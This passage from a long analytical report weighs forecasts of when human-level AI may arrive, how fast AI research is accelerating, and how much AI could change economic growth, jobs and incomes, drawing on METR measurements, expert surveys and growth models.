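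Each discovery makes the next one harder, so a steady pace of progress needs an ever larger research staff. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 by March 2025. Todd expects such growth to slow in the early 2030s as companies run out of talented people to hire. If growth in both inputs slows dramatically, he thinks progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

He concludes that by about 2028 to 2032, either AI will earn enough money and do enough research to sustain its own progress, or the yearly chance of reaching human-level AI will fall. Suppose, with invented figures, that each doubling of computing power has an 8% chance of producing human-level AI. The yearly chance is about 12% while computing power triples each year, and about 5% once growth slows to 56% a year. If the slowdown starts in 2030, the chance of arrival between the start of 2027 and the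 end of 2035 is 51%, with 33 percentage points before 2030 and 18 after that. Without a slowdown it would be 70%. A slowdown on this scale would make arrival in the early 2030s less likely than in the late 2020s, but still plausible.

Todd describes three futures and gives each a rough probability, assuming no major pause in development:

- **Fast (40%).** AI with transformative effects arrives within a few years, perhaps as early as 2027.
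- **Medium (30%).** Progress starts to slow around 2029, but companies are close enough by then to get there before 2036.
- **Other (30%).** This includes a long future in which AI becomes excellent at clearly defined tasks but can't handle ill-defined projects that take months.

He warns that these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day", so his probability for the fast future could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. The futures are about transformative effects, so the first two figures can't be added to get a 70% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2035. In some versions of the medium future, AI takes over coding in the early 2030s and needs another three to ten years to outperform experts generally.

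The supply limits are uncertain too. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the last five years, and it could spend far more if AI were earning trillions. AI companies could also pay two or three times as much for power, since electricity is a small part of their costs.

### What the task horizons measure

The trend forecasters cite most often comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and give the same tasks to an AI agent. They fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in that human time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

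A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and regular staff would often be quicker.

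*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 it has doubled about every four months. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Researchers can't estimate a model's horizon reliably unless the model fails enough tasks, and the best models were completing nearly every task in the collection.

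*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives results from a new collection with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

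Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. At 80% reliability, Todd puts the horizon at about three hours in September 2026. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon would have to double 9.4 times. At four months per doubling, AI would reach it in late 2029.

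That date depends on several assumptions:

- The doubling time stays at four months, even if growth in computing power slows from 2029.
- A one-year horizon is enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it's unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.
- METR's tasks are a fair sample of real software work.
- AI that can do the coding soon learns to do most other cognitive work.
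- No war, economic crisis or deliberate pause interrupts development.

The required task length has a fairly small effect on the date. If Kokotajlo had kept his three-year requirement, the date would be only about six months later.

### Weaker results on real work

OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks their staff give it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates from this data that AI can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates for the newest models based on METR's tasks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

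The table repeats the extrapolation to year-long tasks from both starting points.

| 80% horizon in autumn 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours (METR's tasks) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Early 2036 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's own work) | Early 2031 | Spring 2034 | 2039 |

Naam's lower starting point adds only 14 months with a four-month doubling time. His claim about slower growth is the more serious challenge, because a one-year doubling time moves the date past 2035 from either starting point. The evidence for it is still limited, because five months is a short period and researchers may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

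AI also does worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had previously found that agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

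This pattern follows from how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful reasoning more likely. That works well for mathematics and code, but less well for choosing a research direction, where it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

Todd considers this the strongest argument against his view. If coding is half of a software engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer gets only 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) = about 1.8 times as much done, because the other half takes as long as before. He replies that METR has found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection, though AI started from a lower level on them. He also expects AI to grade other AI's answers in fields without automatic checks, because it is easier to recognise a good strategy than to invent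 one. The test with philosophical arguments counts against the second reply, because the models were worse than people at grading.

Hassabis has also said that AI still lacks some abilities, including learning continually from experience, keeping track of information over long tasks, and reasoning without basic mistakes (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). Even so, he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.

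### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If AI does much of the research, the shortage of researchers after 2030 might not matter. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to estimate how much AI was contributing to research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

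Lifland and colleagues calculate that the use of AI alone is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In Todd's scenario, slower growth in computing power would cut progress to about two fifths of its historical pace. If the speed-up lasted, and AI researchers could manage with the computing power available for experiments, progress would instead be about two thirds of its historical pace.

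The effect would be much larger if each generation of AI sped up the next one by more. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation on that basis gives superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, whereas the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord reproduced gave only a 28% chance of human-level AI by January 2029.

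Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR's estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further caveats that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

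The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Both could be right, because companies also spend on experiments, data and staff.

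Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with their best internal model. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, and one of its experiments shows why. In early 2025 it randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with the tools, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

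The AI Futures Project's new dates deserve some caution for another reason. Before METR's report, even the project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. The team then kept only the runs of its model that matched METR's estimate, and these gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. A model that gave METR's estimate such a low probability may be wrong about the future in other ways. Several of the team's simpler methods also rely on data from Anthropic, so they aren't independent of each other. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the update goes in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

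### The record of past forecasts

Recent forecasts of what AI could do have mostly been too cautious. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September 2026. He predicted a score of 23% on a competitive programming test by the end of 2026, but AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, did worse than he did. They thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

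The most striking miss is in the AI Impacts survey, where the researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after the researchers answered. Mathematicians haven't formally validated it yet, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027.

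He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that on these tests a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Other forecasts have been too early. Todd found that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly, and that things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, even as AI was beating forecasts in mathematics. That question requires a single system to pass every test on a fixed list, including an old Atari game, so one neglected test can delay the date. Hassabis's estimate has moved in both directions. It was three to five years in January 2025, five to ten that December, and two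 to three in October 2026.

Nearly all the forecasts that proved too cautious were about revenue or about problems with checkable answers. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A planner should therefore expect AI to keep beating forecasts in mathematics and coding, but can't assume that forecasts of human-level AI are too late by the same margin.

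### Plausible or probable by 2035

AI will probably take over most software development by 2035. In four of the extrapolation's six cases, AI can do year-long tasks before then. The other two cases would happen only if progress slowed to a third of its recent pace.

Human-level AI is clearly plausible by 2035, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is probable. Todd puts the chance above 50%, and his figure could be as high as 70% if his medium future always ended in human-level AI by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave roughly 40% for 2050, so its figure for 2035 must be lower. Weighting the two equally gives somewhere between 25% and 55%. The panel answered before METR's November results, which is a reason to lean towards the upper half of that range. Expecting AI to improve as quickly at work that can't be checked automatically as it did at mathematics would be a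 reason to go higher still.

The same range is reasonable for transformative AI, since Todd gives it about a 70% chance of arriving before 2036 and Ord's median is 2038. Machines that outperform people at every task, including physical ones, are plausible by 2035 but not probable, because robotics lags. Replacing all human labour by then is implausible, because it would require robots in every trade and faster adoption than any previous technology has achieved.

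## How large the economic change could be

Even if a finance ministry knew human-level AI would arrive in 2032, it would still have to decide how large an economic change to prepare for. Published estimates range from 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of 30% a year or more.

### Readings of "10 times the industrial revolution"

The best-known comparison comes from Demis Hassabis, who predicted in August 2025 that AI would bring a change ten times bigger than the industrial revolution "and maybe 10 times faster" (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*). The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him in 2026 without the "maybe", describing AGI as "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", spread over a decade instead of a century. In a Stanford conversation that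 McDowell (2026) published in June, he multiplied the two tens to get "a hundred X" and said this was probably an underestimate.

Hassabis didn't say in any of these remarks what would be ten times as large. An economist would probably start with output per head. If industrialisation doubled British output per head in a century, it grew by 0.7% a year. The doubling is a round figure, because historians' estimates vary with the dates they choose. The phrase has at least three readings. Their growth rates are calculated from the assumed doubling, and Hassabis hasn't endorsed any of them.

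| Reading | Output per head after ten years | Growth per year | An income of $50,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling in a decade | 2 times | 7% | $100,000 |
| Ten times the percentage gain in a decade | 11 times | 27% | $550,000 |
| Ten doublings in a decade | 1,024 times | 100% | $51 million |

On the 7% reading, the change would be ten times faster than industrialisation but no larger. "A hundred X" fits ten doublings best, since that is ten times as many doublings in a tenth of the time, but it is hard to believe that Hassabis expects everyone to become a multimillionaire by 2040. He may not be thinking of output. At Stanford he talked about curing diseases and travelling to the stars, and said he was astounded that economists still ask where AI shows up in GDP.

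Even a single industrial revolution has no agreed size. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) models AI on the scale of one industrial revolution as raising growth in output per head to 4.1% a year by 2100, compared with 1.8% without AI. Output per head would then double every 17 years, about six times as fast as in the British Industrial Revolution. An official who labels a column "ten industrial revolutions", as in the ministry's table of losses, should therefore put a growth rate beside the label.

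### Published estimates as yearly growth

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the usual low estimate. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average saving on that work. He estimated that about 20% of tasks in the American economy were exposed to AI, that firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, and that automation would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. The product, 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144, is a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. Allowing for a modest rise in investment, he put the total gain in GDP at 0.93% to 1.16%, or about 0.1% a year. A large investment boom would raise it to 1.56% at most.

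He later told Guggenheim that AI might do about 10% of tasks within ten years, roughly double the share in this calculation. With the same savings, the productivity gain would still be only about 0.14% a year. But the calculation covers cheaper ways of doing existing tasks and leaves out new products and faster science, the main reasons anyone expects a much larger effect.

Other estimates need converting to annual growth rates before anyone can compare them, and the conversion can go wrong. McKinsey estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, or about 3.3% of world output at the midpoint. This is a one-time increase in the level of output, so spread over ten years it adds about 0.3% a year. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Environmental Quality through Technical Change* (2024) instead treats it as 3.3% growth every year,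 which comes to 33% over a decade, ten times the gain that McKinsey's estimate implies.

The same paper reports that Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get 100% growth over ten years, or about 7% a year, in a model where AI eventually does everything people can do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Korinek, in a separate 2024 paper, modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. At that rate, productivity would rise more than fivefold in a decade.

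The highest figures come from people who expect AI to automate research as well as production. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson used economic models and the long history of growth to examine the possibility of the economy growing about 30% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that growth could reach 30% a year or more. He argued by analogy with the jump in growth from industrialisation rather than from a model fitted to data.

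The table adds estimates from Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the OECD, and the results of a survey of economists. A plus sign marks growth that AI would add to the existing trend. The other figures are total growth.

| Estimate | Method | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Share of tasks affected, times cost saved | +0.1 points |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | Budget model, to 2035 | +0.15 points |
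| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Share of work that AI could automate | +0.7 points |
| OECD (2025) | Model of how exposed each industry is | +0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity |
| Economists' median for 2045–2049 | Survey | 2.5% |
| Same economists, with rapid AI progress | Survey | 3.5% |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | Model in which AI learns every task | About 7% |
| Korinek (2024) | Model of the economy after AGI | Over 18% (productivity) |
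| Davidson (2021) | Growth models and history | About 30% |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Historical analogy | 30% or more |

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the wide gap between the figures mainly to the fact that AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. The low estimates assume AI about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They are reasonable on that assumption, but the ministry is asking about human-level AI, and Acemoglu's 0.1% could be a poor guide to that even if it is exactly right about the AI of 2024.

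### A survey that held AI progress fixed

If O'Neill and colleagues are right, people who imagine the same AI should expect similar growth. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking respondents what would happen to the American economy at three stated levels of AI progress.

The researchers surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, calls the economists "leading", but only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names the researchers approached. About 3% of the experts invited completed the survey. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for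 differences in experience and location between those who took part and those who didn't.

Each scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than any freelance software engineer |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Years of research done in months or days |
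| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

An ability counts only if AI can match people on cost and reliability, but it doesn't have to be in use. The rapid scenario goes further than human-level AI because it includes physical work. If robotics keeps lagging, human-level AI would fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios. Progress has been uneven. For 2030, the moderate scenario requires AI that can finish software tasks that take a person a working week. The best models could already do this by November 2026, though perhaps not as reliably as people.

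The next table gives each group's median forecast for yearly GDP growth, with the two kinds of AI expert combined. "Overall" is what respondents actually expect, without assuming any particular outcome for AI.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
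| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' 2.5% growth forecast is above the usual official and private forecasts, which Karger and colleagues put at 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, the economists expect 3.5%. With the extra percentage point compounding each year, the American economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% larger than the $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast. Still, the United States has grown at 3.5% over a full decade before, most recently from 1992 to 2001.

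The economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario than about the overall forecast. The typical economist's 80% interval for growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress runs from 1% to 7%. The mildest reading of Hassabis's phrase is therefore at the top of that interval, and the readings of 27% and 100% are far above it.

The comparison isn't exact, because Hassabis's phrase, as converted above, is about output per head, while the survey asked about total American GDP, which also grows with the population. The periods also differ. If human-level AI arrived around 2030 and transformed the economy within a decade, most of the extra growth would come in the 2030s, between the two periods in the survey. One economist who took part noticed this problem, reasoning that growth after 2045 could be much lower if AI spread through the economy between 2040 and 2045 than if it spread later.

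Medians also don't show the most extreme answers. One economist entered 20% as the best case for 2050 and −100% as the worst, citing at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to catastrophe. A superforecaster who put the chance of human extinction at 40% if AGI is developed also entered −100%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges instead of taking medians, the top of the 80% interval rose from 7% to 8.4%.

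The researchers also caution that the survey may have kept answers close to historical rates by displaying a graph of past growth next to each question. Someone looking at 45 years of growth below 6% may hesitate to write 15%. Still, respondents had good reasons to expect limits on growth, which the next section examines.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Karger and colleagues divided the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into its sources. Disagreement about what the economy would do at a given level of AI accounted for 16%, and disagreement about how fast AI would improve accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was the economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers of "We Must Act Now", had argued the opposite in 2025, saying that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about how capable AI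 will become.

The researchers acknowledge that two people who both consider the rapid scenario may picture different systems, one that barely meets the description and one that far exceeds it. Some of what looks like disagreement about the economy would then be disagreement about AI. The rapid scenario also sets no upper limit on AI capability, so respondents could not give a separate forecast for the kind of superintelligence that Aschenbrenner describes.

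O'Neill and colleagues could still be right about the published estimates, since those assume very different AI. But the survey shows that settling how capable AI will be would leave much of the disagreement in place. In the pooled forecasts, the standard deviation of growth to 2030 is 1.49 percentage points. It would fall by only 9%, to 1.36, if the economists learned that rapid progress wouldn't happen, and would rise to 1.98 if they learned that it would. A finance ministry with a perfect forecast of AI's abilities might therefore be less sure about growth than it was before.

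### Work, incomes and wealth

The ministry's income-support system depends more on jobs than on GDP. Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. This share was 62.6% in the United States at the start of 2025. The economists' median forecast for 2050 is 58.3% overall and 55% with rapid AI progress.

Much of that fall would happen anyway as the population ages. The economists expected participation of 59.2% in 2050 even with slow progress, so rapid progress would lower it by a further 4.2 points. Among about 270 million adults, that is 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs. This averages about 400,000 a year over 25 years, which a country the size of the United States could probably handle with its existing benefits.

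However, the economists' 80% interval goes down to 45.5%. At that rate, about 46 million fewer Americans would be in the labour force than at the 2025 rate, for all reasons combined. The ministry would need its new system far more in this case than at the median, and the economists see roughly a one in ten chance of a rate that low or lower if progress is rapid.

The unemployment rate might rise only slightly, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The economists expect a rate of 6% in 2050 with rapid AI progress, one point higher than their overall forecast. A ministry that watched only the unemployment rate could miss most of the people its system is meant to help.

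Economists expect the median household to earn $93,175 in 2050 at 2023 prices, or $100,000 with rapid AI progress. That household would be only 7% better off in an economy 25% larger. The AI experts expect faster growth than the economists do, but they forecast a lower median income under rapid progress, at $95,000.

The richest tenth of households owned 71.2% of American wealth in 2023. The economists' median forecast for 2050 is 75% overall and 80% with rapid progress, a level the United States last reached in 1939. The superforecasters expect about 75% in either case.

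Economists also expect workers' share of output to fall, from about 55% in 2025 to 50% in 2050 in their overall forecast and 45% with rapid progress. These shares cover only businesses outside farming. If they are applied roughly to the whole economy, workers would earn $21.9 trillion in the overall forecast and $24.6 trillion with rapid progress. Rapid progress would therefore raise workers' income by about 13%, and income from capital by 38%. A ministry that pays for benefits by taxing wages would collect much less of the extra growth than the GDP figures suggest, just when more people might need support.

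### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures the market value of what an economy produces, so it can miss much of what AI does for people. Suppose someone stops paying an accountant $300 a year and gets the same help from a free chatbot. That person is $300 better off, but recorded spending on accountancy falls by $300. GDP recovers only if the person spends the money on something else or the accountant finds other work. One economist in the survey similarly noted that many uses of ChatGPT add nothing to the transactions that GDP records.

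Falling prices can also distort GDP. Suppose a clinic sells 1,000 diagnoses a year at $100 each. AI cuts the price to $10, and patients buy 3,000. The clinic's sales fall from $100,000 to $30,000, although it provides three times as many diagnoses. Statisticians adjust GDP for price changes, so if they recognise the AI diagnosis as the same service, they will correctly record that output has tripled. If they treat it as a new product, they may miss the fall in price and record a decline. Both problems make GDP understate AI's benefits, which partly supports Hassabis's impatience with economists who look for AI's effects only in GDP.

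Other omissions can make GDP overstate how well people are doing. An economy can grow by 25% while most of the gain goes to a tenth of its households. It can also grow through harmful activities. Acemoglu's 2024 paper gives the example of AI designed to manipulate people online, which can earn money and so add to GDP while leaving its users worse off.

Environmental damage can also cancel part of the gain. Ye and colleagues estimate that, with today's weak climate policies, AI on the scale of the industrial revolution would add 0.8°C to global warming by 2100. The resulting costs would offset about a quarter of AI's economic benefits. With the best possible carbon tax, they would offset only about 1%.

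O'Neill and colleagues go further and reject growth as a goal for rich countries, arguing that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met. Many economists would dispute that, but the economists in the survey didn't expect faster growth to make Americans happier either. On a scale from 0 to 10, Americans rated their lives at 6.7 in 2024. The economists' median forecast for 2050 is also 6.7 overall, and 6.5 if AI progress is rapid.

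## What could limit growth after human-level AI

Growth forecasts for a world with very capable AI run from 3.5% a year, the median among economists in Karger and colleagues' study, to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 30% or more. Much of the gap comes from how much weight people give to bottlenecks and feedback. A bottleneck is a task or input that nobody can speed up, so it holds back everything that depends on it. Feedback raises growth because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, or earns the money that pays for more of it.

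### Why free work doesn't bring unlimited output

If architectural drawings became free, a building firm could put up more houses for the same money, but it would still need bricklayers for every one. Economists measure this dependence with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, or how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks complement one another, and no amount of one can replace the rest.

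Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of the economy's costs become free and unlimited, and everyone else carries on as before. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

With σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the factor is 1 ÷ (1 − s). Making 2% of tasks free raises output by about 2%, making half free doubles it, and making 90% free raises it tenfold. Similarly, someone who can skip nine of a job's ten equally long steps finishes ten times as many jobs, but the remaining step still takes as long as before.

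This calculation assumes that the people who used to do the free tasks contribute nothing afterwards. If they instead move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each remaining task gets 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as much labour, and output rises by that factor again. The table also assumes that people did all the work to begin with.

| Share of tasks that becomes free | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves |
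|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |

Whether displaced workers find new jobs affects growth as well as spending on benefits. If half of all tasks came to cost nothing to do and the people who had done them never found other work, the economy would lose half of its potential output.

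*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses σ = 0.3. Studies of how easily machines replace labour mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits because they include firms' freedom to automate more tasks. The history of computers is consistent with a low σ, which means that when something becomes very cheap and its complements don't, people spend a smaller share of their income on it. The number of transistors on a chip has grown 50-million-fold since the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

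Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the cognitive work a remote worker could do accounts for about a third of GDP. Making that work free would raise GDP by just under 20% at the same σ. If the displaced office workers then doubled the workforce in the remaining jobs, with no extra machines, the total gain would be nearly 50%. With σ = 0.5, free cognitive work would raise GDP by 50% without the displaced workers taking other jobs and by 100% with them doing so.

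These are one-off gains from a fixed set of tasks, without new investment or faster science.

### Weak links in past and future automation

Jones and Tonetti call bottleneck tasks "weak links" and use them to explain growth since 1950. They estimate that machines in American business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, they would have missed 87% of productivity growth up to 2023.

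In the model of the future, automation produces new ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. The model is run with two sets of numbers.

- **AI continues the historical pattern.** Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant.
- **The whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did.** Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can ever do.

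Once the model predicts infinite income, it is no longer a usable guide. Even in the fast case, the explosion takes about 40 years, because growth can't take off until machines have replaced people in the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, reaches the same conclusion about timing but warns that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner. An AI system that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system, and damage to that one link would hurt the whole economy.

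Neither set of numbers fits the ministry's question well. In the first, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, whereas human-level AI might make most office work automatable within a few years. The second starts from 4% growth, twice the rate that Jones notes the United States has averaged for 150 years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) also argues that automation will come earlier than Jones allows, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the wider dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

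The historical estimates are also less reliable than their precision suggests. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimated advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also warn that the numbers may change because the paper is a draft.

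### How AI research can feed on itself

Tom Davidson's 2021 report used history to argue that feedback can accelerate growth. For thousands of years, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, and growth slowly accelerated. The loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore it, because a society can turn extra output into extra AI workers as fast as it can build the hardware.

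The standard equation for producing ideas shows what this requires. Let A be the level of technology and R the amount of research. Then

yearly improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β),

where δ is a constant, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ × R^λ ÷ A^β. If the amount of research stays the same, growth slows as A rises.

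Once AI does the research, better technology increases the amount of research done. If R rises in proportion to A^η, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λη − β). Growth therefore keeps accelerating if r = λη ÷ β is above 1. Here r is the number of times AI research capacity doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

The size of r matters, as well as whether it is above or below 1. Suppose researchers never duplicate work, computing power is fixed, and the first doubling of AI research capacity takes a year.

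| r | Each doubling takes | Capacity becomes infinite in the model after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | Never |
| 1.07 | 4% less time than the last | About 23 years |
| 2 | 29% less time than the last | About 3.4 years |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that r is probably above 1 because AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, the first systems to fully automate AI development might produce far better ones within months, without extra computing power.

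*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to the whole economy. Progress in one field can speed up research in another, and higher output can pay for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these loops together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. As a simplified example, suppose software research has an r of 0.9, but better software also raises output enough to buy computing power that adds another 0.2. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates even though neither loop would be enough alone.

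In their simulation, AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Their main disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is over that condition. If software improved without limit but nobody used it to automate anything else, it would add about 1% or 2% to GDP.

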